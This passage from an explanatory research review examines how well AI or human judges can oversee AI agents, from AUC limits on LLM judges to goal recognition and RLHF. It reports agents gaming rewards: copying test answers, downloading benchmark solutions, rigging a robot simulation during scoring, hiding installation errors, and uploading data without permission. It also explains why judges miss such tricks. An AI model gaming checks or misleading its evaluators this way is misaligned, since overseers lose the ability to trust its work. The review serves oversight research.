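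Paul Christiano, whose alignment ideas rely heavily on delegation, replied that an overseer doesn't need to judge every possible program. If she can't tell whether a program will stop, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously will. Wentworth's more practical worry is that an agent trying to fool her would look for work that seems obviously fine but isn't. Christiano expects that other AI systems could find the trick and that she could easily confirm it once they pointed it out. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and thought laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks with this kind of help. Wentworth answered that juries are notoriously unreliable, even though each side's lawyer tries to expose the other's mistakes.

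Wentworth says in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that handing alignment work to AI would make total sense if he thought, as Christiano does, that checking was generally easy. He expects instead that the work would be bad in ways nobody noticed, as he thinks most of the goods in his house are, because people don't know what to pay attention to. One reader objected that a refrigerator's hidden faults are irrelevant unless building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. This is a fair point about whether checking is easier than doing, but an overseer also needs checking to be easy enough for her to do, and the manager at the parcel company can neither write the software nor check it.

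Some of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of work as the same. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) divide the gap between checking and doing into three kinds. A factual gap is like the difference between picking a name from a list and recalling it without the list. A computational gap exists when a solution is harder to find than to check, as with a sudoku. An aesthetic gap exists when someone can recognize great prose but can't write it.

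Davidson and colleagues trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a fictional disease. The models learned to recognize the right answers before they could produce them, and for a while they recognized answers well above chance while producing almost none. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answers much faster than the ability to recognize them. So a model can judge some answers it could not have produced, at least when they are facts from its training.

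Recognition also failed to update fully when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones, so a judge like this would approve an outdated answer.

### A judge that solves the problem itself

Researchers call a judge reference-free if it has no correct answer to compare with. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, describe such a judge as a "latent solver," which works out its own answer and checks whether the agent's answer matches. They make three assumptions:

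- The judge's own answer is correct with probability c, whatever the agent answered.
- When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the wrong answers. If there are k possible answers, k − 1 of them are wrong.
- The judge scores the agent's answer 1 if it matches its own and 0 if it doesn't.

A judge's AUC measures how well it tells correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

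Suppose a judge approves a share T of correct answers and a share F of incorrect ones. Given one of each, it ranks the correct answer higher with probability T(1 − F), ranks the incorrect answer higher with probability F(1 − T), and otherwise ties them. Its AUC is therefore 1/2 + (T − F)/2.

A latent solver approves a correct answer whenever its own answer is correct, so T = c. To approve an incorrect answer, it has to be wrong itself, which has probability 1 − c, and also make the same mistake as the agent, which has probability 1/(k − 1). So F = (1 − c)/(k − 1), and the formula becomes:

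AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

For example, a judge that correctly answers 62.6% of four-option questions approves 62.6% of the agent's correct answers and 12.5% of the incorrect ones, which is a third of the remaining 37.4%. Its AUC is 0.5 + (0.626 − 0.125)/2, or about 0.75. A judge that guessed would have a c of 1/4 and an AUC of exactly 0.5. If the answers are free text, k is practically unlimited and two wrong answers almost never match, so the AUC becomes (1 + c)/2. The same accuracy would then give an AUC of 0.81.

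The formula gives an upper limit on the judge's AUC, because the judge and the agent often make the same mistakes. Both may be language models trained on similar text, so they may choose the same wrong option. If the judge in the example approved 30% of incorrect answers instead of 12.5%, its AUC would fall to 0.66. If it approved incorrect answers as often as correct ones, it would be no better than guessing, even with a c well above 1/4. Random noise in the judge's scores also pulls its AUC toward 0.5.

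An AUC can also be misleadingly high. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the agent gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. A judge that approves every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one will have an AUC of 0.9 without reading the answers. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question where they can.

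### Testing the formula

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a system that repeatedly revises an agent's written instructions. The system normally keeps a revision only if the agent then answers more questions correctly. The researchers also had LLM judges score the answers, but the system did not use these scores to decide which revisions to keep. The agent was Claude Haiku, and the judges were Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku.

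| Questions | Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Upper limit on AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Facts, free text | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Facts, free text | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Sonnet solved only slightly more of the mathematics questions than it would have by guessing, and it could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This result applies only to Sonnet, and under the formula, a model that can solve more of the questions could judge them better. On the factual questions, Haiku was the better solver but the worse judge. It was judging answers from another copy of itself, so it may have shared more of the agent's mistakes.

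Haiku's AUC on the science questions is above the limit. The agent answered each question only once, so Chen and colleagues could not compare answers to the same question, and differences in difficulty may have inflated the result. Haiku may also be better at solving a problem when it can see a proposed answer. Its accuracy would have to rise from 54% to about 69% to explain the result. Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognize facts they can't produce, so some increase is plausible. But this explanation also makes the limit hard to refute, because a direct test measures only how well a judge solves problems without seeing an answer.

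Four judges from outside the Claude family showed a similar pattern, with AUCs of 0.31 to 0.57 on mathematics and 0.67 to 0.80 on facts. Two of them answered 37% and 42% of the science questions correctly, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but their AUCs were slightly below 0.5. Doing better than guessing is therefore necessary for a judge to be useful, but not sufficient.

A judge's published accuracy is a poor guide to c. Sonnet got 84.0% of the science questions it finished within its word limit right, which is the kind of figure that gets published, but only 62.6% of all the questions. On similar questions that it was less likely to have seen in training, it got 54.7%. For new questions with four options, the formula would therefore put the limit on its AUC at 0.70, whereas using the 84.0% would put it at 0.89.

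Chen and colleagues also let judges decide which revisions to keep. On mathematics, the final agent answered 36.3% of questions correctly when the system used the known answers to decide, 35.0% when it kept revisions at random and 23.8% when a judge decided. The judge accepted half of the revisions that made the agent worse. Its AUC on stored answers had been 0.43, which means it had a slight tendency to rate incorrect answers above correct ones.

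A better judge, with an AUC of 0.74 on the factual questions, accepted no harmful revisions but rejected 44% of the helpful ones. The agent's final accuracy was 82.5% with this judge, 87.5% with random choices and 90.8% with the known answers. With only two or three runs of each kind, the difference between this judge and random choices could easily be due to chance. The runs also don't show how well such a judge would work in long training, when an agent has many more chances to learn what the judge accepts.

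The latent solver model applies only when a question has a single correct answer and the judge grades without a rubric or outside evidence. Chen and colleagues accept that checking can be easier than solving when the judge can take a shortcut, such as noticing the wrong units or testing one step of a proof. They have not extended the model to open-ended work such as writing, where answers are not simply right or wrong. The model therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth, but it explains what happens when a judge has no shortcut.

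### What a correct answer adds

A judge that has the correct answer only needs to compare it with the agent's. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps, mainly with questions about business and finance. They compared LLM judges' verdicts on 1,200 model responses with people's labels of correct or incorrect. The judges did poorly on questions they could not answer correctly themselves. They agreed with the human labels much more closely when given reference answers written by people. A weaker judge with good reference answers agreed with the labels more than a stronger judge did without them.

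The human labels are not perfect either. In the published data, one response about pension plans has one "correct" label and two "not sure" labels.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used questions about perovskite solar cells that a judge could rarely solve from memory. Many ask for a statistic, such as a median, across many published papers. The researchers computed the correct answers to 755 questions from records of 45,441 experimental devices. Six systems then answered every question, using the same small model but different ways of looking things up. Only 20.4% of the systems' 4,530 answers were correct.

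Three judges graded these answers when given the correct answer, the material the system had retrieved, or neither. The AUCs in the table are calculated from the approval rates.

| Judge | Extra information | Incorrect answers approved | Correct answers rejected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.79 |
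| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct answer | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.60 |

Both small Qwen models did better with the correct answer than Opus did without it, which supports Krumdick and colleagues' finding about weaker judges. The retrieved material hardly helped Opus, because it contained at most eight passages, too few to establish a median across hundreds of papers.

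Without the correct answers, Opus still did much better than guessing, although it could not have computed most of those answers itself. It may have recognized implausible claims, or known which kinds of question the systems usually got wrong. On questions about comparing two materials or describing a trend over several years, its verdicts were no better than chance.

Judges' mistakes can also make a bad system look good. One of the six systems looked nothing up, and only 4.2% of its answers were correct. When the judges weren't given the correct answers, both Qwen judges ranked this system first, and Qwen3-8B approved 91.3% of its incorrect answers. The best system, which searched the database of devices directly, misled Opus most easily. Opus approved 46.6% of that system's incorrect answers, compared with between 6% and 11% for the systems that searched text. When Opus could see the database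 queries, it could spot errors such as computing a mean instead of a median, but it still approved 26.0% of the incorrect answers. Checking the queries is the kind of shortcut that the latent solver model leaves out.

Han and colleagues also show why a judge's overall score can be misleading. With the retrieved material, Opus put the six systems' combined accuracy at 20.8%, which was almost exactly right, but only because it rejected about as many correct answers as it approved incorrect ones.

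Correct answers help an overseer a great deal, but another model may not be able to write them reliably. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models are much better at judging a single answer than at writing the standard that decides which answers are acceptable. Models that judged individual programs fairly well wrote sets of tests that only 19% to 42% of correct programs passed. The tests often required things that were not in the task description.

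When the models had to list every acceptable answer, they usually left some out. A reviewer has nothing to question when an entry is missing, and models asked to review such lists caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones.

In most of the experiments, the models answered without reasoning first. Reasoning closed the gap when a simple rule defined the acceptable answers, but it did not reliably improve the tests. Discarding every set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct worked better. The remaining sets wrongly rejected at most 5% of correct programs, compared with 58% to 92% before, but only 5% to 39% of the sets were left. This method also requires one correct program, which the manager at the parcel company would have to get from someone she trusts.

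### How many expert labels a judge can save

An overseer with a few expert labels can use them to correct a judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge approves 80% of an agent's 10,000 answers. Experts then check 100 more answers and find that the judge's approval rate on them is five percentage points higher than the share that are correct. The overseer can then estimate the agent's accuracy at 75%. Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from the small number of expert labels, so more verdicts from the judge soon stop helping.

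*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on such corrections. When the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the agent's answers, the judge can save at most half of the expert labels. For example, 100 expert labels combined with any number of judge verdicts are worth at most 200 expert labels alone.

The proof depends on the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The best possible correction multiplies the value of each expert label by at most:

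1 / (1 − r²)

Dorner and colleagues show that r² is at most 1/2 when the judge is no more accurate than the agent. Such a judge adds little, even if its verdicts are usually right. For example, if the agent is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong.

A more realistic judge might approve 95% of that agent's correct answers and reject 45% of its incorrect ones. Its verdicts would still be right 90% of the time, but r² would be about 0.18, so 100 expert labels would be worth about 121 labels without the judge.

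Without expert labels, a judge can rank agents that are more accurate than it is in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Agent A gets the same 70 right and 10 more, and agent B gets those 70 right and 20 more. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from the judge's own, so it marks A wrong on 10 questions and B wrong on 20. It gives A 90% and B 80%, although their true scores are 80% and 90%.

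The limit is looser for a judge that is more accurate than the agent. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, each expert label can be worth up to four. In tests with yes-or-no verdicts on two common benchmarks, however, gains exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit also applies to human crowdworkers if they are no more accurate than the agent. It concerns estimates of average accuracy, so even with the best possible correction, an overseer may not know whether a particular answer is right.

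### Judging research proposals

A research proposal has no answer key, so the best available standard is what experienced researchers think of it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict researchers' opinions of AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

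At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, hardly more often than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgments that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

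The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. With little reasoning effort, it did so only 48% of the time. None of the other models did clearly better than guessing, including Opus 4.6, which had written the proposals. In this sense, producing proposals was easier than judging them, the reverse of the usual gap. But a model can write many proposals without writing good ones, and people also found these proposals hard to judge.

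Some of the models' errors had little to do with research judgment. Changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's estimate of which one researchers preferred by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric in their instructions advised against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

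A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. With more time, both might have given better-considered opinions.

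## Can a judge name an AI agent's goal when it cannot grade the work?

The manager at the parcel company can't tell whether an edit to the software helps, but she might still recognize that the agent is trying to correct the charges. If naming a goal takes less skill than grading the work, a judge asked about both should be more reliable about the goal. In the closest available test of this, published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues gave LLM judges the same four questions that people had answered about each step of a computer task.

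### Labeling each step of a computer task

The judges were three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of price and probably of size. Each judge received a whole trajectory at once, including the agent's written reasoning and sometimes hundreds of screenshots, along with the list of subgoals. The table shows how well the judges' labels, made at the highest reasoning setting, matched human labels. The top row shows how well a second person matched those human labels when labeling the same steps independently.

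| Judge | Which subgoal? | Achievable? | Progress? | Completed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| Sol | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 |
| Terra | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 |
| Luna | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 |

These scores are averages of two F1 scores, one for "yes" answers and one for "no" answers. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's yes answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true yeses that the judge finds:

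F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaging the F1 scores for yes and no prevents a judge from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. People considered the subgoal achievable on 84.7% of steps, so a judge that always said yes would be right that often. But its F1 would be 92 for yes and 0 for no, for an average of only 46. Sol's 61.9 is a modest improvement on that.

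Wang and colleagues counted a label only if the judge had answered the previous question correctly. For example, a judge's answer about progress counted only on steps where it had picked the right subgoal and correctly said whether that subgoal was achievable. This stops one mistake from lowering every later score, but it also leaves many of the steps that confused the judge out of the completion scores. A simpler measure suggests that judges can indeed recognize a finished subgoal. In 94.1% of cases, Sol was right about whether the agent had completed a given subgoal by the end, compared with 95.6% for people.

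The judges were therefore nearly as good as people at telling what a step was for and whether the agent had finished, but much worse at telling whether it could succeed or was getting closer. Luna did as well as Sol on subgoals but 22 points worse on progress, which fits the idea that naming a goal takes less skill than evaluating the work. More reasoning did not fix the weakest answers. Sol called the subgoal unachievable on 9.7% of steps with no reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning, while people did so on 15.3%.

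Wang and colleagues suspect that the judges did worse on achievability and progress because these questions are more subjective. For example, a menu option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu. Subjectivity probably explains part of the gap, but two people still agreed with each other on these questions far more than the judges agreed with people.

A more serious problem is that the judges had little to infer about the agent's goals. The list gave the subgoals in the order the agent had to complete them, and under the instructions each step could serve only the previous step's subgoal or the next one on the list. With about nine subgoals in 55 steps, a judge mainly had to notice the few points where the agent moved to the next subgoal. The agents also had no reason to hide what they were doing, and their written reasoning could reveal the subgoal. In one example, the agent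 writes that it needs to open the server folder, and the subgoal is to create a workbook in that folder.

The instructions also asked the judges to name at least one subgoal for each step where possible, whereas the human annotators could answer that a step served no listed subgoal. A judge following these instructions would probably match even a hidden goal to a listed subgoal.

Finally, the three judges could do most of the computer tasks themselves. Sol finished 74.8% of them, Luna 74.4% and Terra 70.8%. The experiment therefore does not show how a judge would label subgoals in a task it could not do. Luna also did the tasks about as well as Sol, so its low score on progress can't be due to being worse at them.

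### Choosing from a list of possible goals

No experiment appears to vary how well judges can do a task while asking them only about the agent's goal. The nearest is *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to identify an agent's goal in planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck. The models received the complete rules, the starting position, some or all of the agent's actions, and a list of possible goals, about 14 on average.

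For comparison, Gusmão and colleagues used a conventional program based on landmarks, which are actions that every route to a goal must include. For example, an agent that wants to move a block from the table to the top of a tower has to pick it up. The program ranks each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has already performed. An answer counted as correct if the true goal ranked first, even in a tie.

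| Observer | 10% of actions visible | 50% visible | All visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |

GPT-OSS did so well with few visible actions partly because it hedged by naming about five goals on average. When it could see every action, it usually named only one goal and was still nearly always right. GPT-4o did no better with the whole record than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior expectations about likely goals, much as people did when Chambon and colleagues showed them only a glimpse of a hand.

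Models differed more on more complicated puzzles. When there were only two possible goals and plans took about five actions, GPT-4o was always right once it had seen the whole plan. In puzzles about moving containers around a dock, where plans took about 52 actions, it was right 25% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-5.4 and 93% for GPT-OSS. A full record of an agent's actions is therefore not enough, because the judge also has to work out which goal they serve. General ability does not seem to guarantee this, since GPT-OSS, a small model with 20 billion parameters, did better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

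The comparison does not show whether the models that recognized goals well were also better at solving the puzzles. All of the models also knew exactly what each action did, while the manager does not know this about her agent's edits.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes conditions under which behavioral experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything and be able to design test environments. The agent must always choose what is best for its goal and behave consistently in new environments. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. The puzzles were more favorable than real work because each record was accurate and the agent was following a plan for one of the listed goals.

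### Detecting reward hacking

An agent that wants a high score and an agent that wants to do the task can take many of the same steps and hand in similar work. Several groups have tested whether LLM judges can tell the difference, with results ranging from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used problems from programming contests. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used prediction tasks with a shortcut planted in the data. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) collected runs from public benchmarks and had people label which ones involved reward hacking.

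| Study | What the judge saw | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | The problem and the finished program | Nearly always, if the problem's tests were sound |
| Prasad and colleagues | The program, a log of the agent's work, its score on new data and the kinds of shortcut planted | 76% of 25 deliberately hard cases |
| Zheng and colleagues | The task, the trajectory and the official result | 36% |
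| Zheng and colleagues, other runs | Records from the system that ran and scored the agent | 96% of runs that received a verdict |

In the contest problems, an agent could open the file of visible tests and copy the expected answers into its program. Seven models judged 308 programs written by two commercial coding agents. On problems with sound tests, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4.1 made no errors and GPT-5 made one. A judge can find copied answers by reading the program, whereas a latent solver would solve the problem first. In the parcel company's software, a judge could notice a table of five parcels and their charges without knowing the right rule for heavy parcels.

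A judge still needs some ability to read programs. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which are older and weaker than the GPT-5 model that wrote half the programs, each made one error on the problems with sound tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older still, missed all four hacks on those problems. Four hacks are very little evidence for the nearly perfect results. People reviewed the programs that a judge or an automatic check had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so an unflagged hack could have been counted as honest work.

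On nine other problems, the tests were faulty. For example, some accepted only one of several correct answers, so an agent with a correct program might still have to copy answers to pass. Every judge missed two or three of the hacks on these problems. In some disputed programs, the agent had calculated the right number and then copied only the number of decimal places the tests expected. GPT-5 called this reward hacking, but the human reviewers did not.

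Gabor and colleagues also found programs that solved only part of the problem, such as one that worked for small inputs and gave the same fixed answer for all large ones. Claude Code, one of the two agents, wrote partial solutions for 20.7% of the problems with sound tests. The researchers put these in a separate category because an agent that cannot solve the problem might write such a program as its best effort. A judge therefore cannot tell from the program alone whether the agent had the wrong goal or lacked the skill.

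### When the judge knows about the shortcut

Prasad and colleagues gave their judges much more help. The judges knew what kinds of shortcut the tasks contained and saw how far the agent's score fell on new data. In one task, the agent has to predict a number for each record in a dataset, where several records can come from the same source (a user or device). The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can raise its score by looking up each source's average. This fails on the new data, which comes entirely from new sources.

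The two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed with each other on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. People then labeled 25 runs chosen for their difficulty, often because the judges had disagreed. Each judge matched the human labels on 19 of the 25 (76%). Because these were hard cases, that rate does not estimate how often the judges are right in general.

A correct verdict would not establish the agent's goal either, because Prasad and colleagues count a run as reward hacking even if the agent unintentionally fitted its solution too closely to the public test. They got better evidence about goals by warning the agent, in half of the runs, against shortcuts that would make the score misleading. In 337 matched pairs of runs, the agent took the shortcut without the warning, and in 282 of those pairs it also took the shortcut with the warning. The lack of a warning alone therefore does not explain most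 of these shortcuts.

Some agents may not have realized they were taking a shortcut. Another model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges called reward hacking. In 59% of them, the agent had identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. The warning also changed what agents wrote more than what they did. Among agents that took the shortcut both with and without the warning, explicit doubts about the method appeared in 26.5% of runs with it and 9.7% without it.

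### What a trajectory leaves out

Two agents with different goals can hand in equally good work. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which an agent has to work out which telecom billing records belong to the same customer. One agent wrote a program to do this from the records. Another downloaded the answers from a public copy of the benchmark and converted them to the required format. Both received full marks, and nothing in the submitted file shows how the agent produced it.

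In another task, an agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. Its program also rewrote the description of the robot so that the robot weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement acceptable. The rewriting happened only when the scoring system ran the program, so the agent itself only edited the file it was supposed to write. The trick was visible in the file, and the file's history helped to show that it was deliberate, because the agent had revised the program so that it could find the robot's description during scoring. Such a repair is strong evidence that an agent wants what the trick achieves.

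Zheng and colleagues also tested a judge that was given only the task, the trajectory and the official result. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. They used Claude Opus 5 throughout their evaluation, so these errors probably weren't due to a weak judge.

The full system adds records of what the agent could access, what it submitted and where the score came from, and uses several LLM auditors to interpret them. It was correct on 96% of the runs where it gave a verdict, but it gave none on 18 of 144. If those count as failures, its accuracy was 84%. The 36% and 96% figures also come from different runs, so the difference between them doesn't cleanly measure what the extra records add.

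*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) explains why a trajectory may not contain the evidence a judge needs. If an agent runs a script, its trajectory shows one command, but not the files the script opens or the computers it contacts. Bühler and colleagues recorded this activity from outside the agent as it attempted 77 tasks three times each. Among tasks where all three attempts passed the tests, the agent read the grading files in 7% of cases and did things unrelated to the task in 18%.

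Complete records of what an agent did can still leave its goal unclear. Bühler and colleagues mention a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent uploaded data to a public website without permission. In a log of network traffic, this could look like an attempt to leak the data, but the agent needed a web address that its browser tool could cite.

### Subtracting the false alarms

A judge that flags many runs will catch many bad ones even if it can't tell them from good ones. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this with a simulated customer-service desk. A scripted agent handled each request correctly, and a program made copies of these runs with one fault in each. In one kind of fault, the agent issues a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible, which the customer won't notice if the amount is right.

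A model with 14 billion parameters judged these runs from the customer's request and the agent's final reply alone. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It could not have seen any of these faults, and it flagged the clean originals exactly as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

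Here Δ was zero for all four kinds of fault. The judge flagged certain kinds of reply even when the run was clean. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund and 10 of 16 in which the customer had already had a refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent passed the request on to a person for another reason. Faults that could occur only when a refund was due therefore seemed easier to catch. When Mohammadi repeated the test on newer software, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the same faults, and Δ was still zero.

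For yes-or-no verdicts on the same runs, the AUC is 1/2 + Δ/2, so a Δ of 0 is no better than guessing and a Δ of 1 is perfect. With pairing, the judge also can't score well by recognizing which requests tend to go wrong.

The table shows how different judges did on the faults that left the reply unchanged.

| Judge | What it saw | What it had to check | Faulty runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
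| 14 billion parameters | Reply only | The reply | 34% to 76%, by kind of fault | 0 |
| 14 billion parameters | Every step | The reply | 69% | 0.69 |
| 14 billion parameters | Every step | Each step | 100% | 1.00 |
| 8 billion parameters | Every step | Each step | 99% | About 0 |

The smallest judge caught nearly every fault because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. The larger judge missed almost a third of the faults when it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply. Its instructions mattered as well as its evidence, so a judge asked only whether the work is good might also miss signs of a wrong goal.

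Telling the judge to check each step did not make it check the reply properly. In another kind of fault, the program added one of four invented statements to the reply, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription. The judge flagged one of these statements every time and the other three only once in 42 runs.

These were all faults of procedure. An agent might skip an eligibility check out of carelessness or because its goal is to close cases quickly, and Mohammadi did not ask the judges to say which. A similar test for goals would need pairs of runs on the same task by agents with different goals, such as models trained to have a hidden objective.

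Zheng and colleagues come fairly close to this. Their full system flagged 50 of 60 runs in which an agent exploited a weakness in a task, and 3 of 50 honest runs on tasks with such a weakness, a difference in rates of 0.77 (0.83 − 0.06). However, the honest agents received guidance based on a correct solution, and the other runs were replays of known hacks, so the two kinds of run may have been easier to tell apart than in ordinary use.

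For the judge that saw only the trajectory, the difference is 0.35 − 0.625, or about −0.28, so it flagged honest runs more often than hacks. Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because a judge that learned nothing from the trajectories would have flagged both equally often. One reason may be that honest agents sometimes do suspicious-looking things, such as reading test files to find out why their work failed, while a successful hack can look like ordinary work.

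## What changes when the agent is trained to please its judge?

In those experiments, a judge's verdict had no effect on how the agent behaved afterward, but developers also use verdicts to train agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the score comes from a judge, training reinforces whatever the judge approves, including behavior it approves by mistake.

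Suppose a judge at the parcel company approves 90% of honest repairs and only 5% of runs that merely make the tests pass. Its approval then favors an honest repair by a likelihood ratio of 18. Suppose also that the approved 5% all use the same unusual shortcut, which the judge always approves. If the company trains the agent on the judge's approval, the shortcut earns a reward every time and an honest repair earns one 90% of the time. An agent that discovers the shortcut will learn to always use it. The likelihood ratio of approval then falls to 0.9, which makes approval slight evidence of the wrong goal, even though the judge would still grade the old runs as accurately as before.

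If the judge made its mistakes at random instead, every shortcut would have the same 5% chance of approval, and training would favor honest repairs. A judge's error rate can therefore matter less than whether an agent can find the errors and repeat them. Training on approval may also give the agent a new goal of winning approval. Researchers can test for this, but most experiments on such training measure only whether the agent's work is correct or honest.

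### An evaluator who sees only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this problem mathematically. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare examples of an agent's behavior and the agent trains on a prediction of their preferences. Their evaluator sees only part of what happens, such as a log, and has to guess the rest. With enough feedback, training produces whatever behavior looks best to her on average:

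J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

J is the true average value of the agent's behavior, and J_obs is how valuable that behavior looks to the judge. E⁺ is the average amount by which she overestimates the value, and E⁻ is the average amount by which she underestimates it.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an agent with the truly best agent. An agent shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the evaluator than the best agent does and she overestimates it more than she overestimates the best agent. It shows overjustification if she underestimates it less than she underestimates the best agent, but its true results are worse. An example of overjustification is a doctoral student who could spend a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he had worked, leaving no time to plan the next week. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to cause the evaluator's mistakes.

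They prove that if the agent that looks best is not actually the best, and the same events always look the same to the evaluator, at least one of the failures must occur. The agent that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the best agent, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. That requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification, or both.

In one of their scenarios, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads the log. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because it is harder to fix. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the installation, so she values an empty log at −1.

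| What the agent does | True average value | How it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |
| Installs and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides any error | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Hiding errors looks best because half the time she sees a success worth 6, and otherwise an empty log. Her 20% may have been accurate for the agents she knew before, but after training every empty log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues note that her scores would be right on average if she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves, but training keeps changing its behavior.

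If the evaluator suspected a hidden failure more than 80% of the time, hiding errors would no longer look best. But suspicion can cause a different problem in a second scenario, where a successful installation normally leaves the log empty. If the evaluator assumes that an empty log means the agent skipped the work, she will teach it to produce long logs that she doesn't want to read.

Trainers can try to correct for what the evaluator could not see, an idea that Lang and Forré later developed. This correction led to the best action in three of four small simulations, while ordinary training never did. One of the three successes was luck, because the feedback was not enough to determine what the evaluator valued.

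### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on people. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had chosen the correct one of two answers to a question about a long text. In the other, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test.

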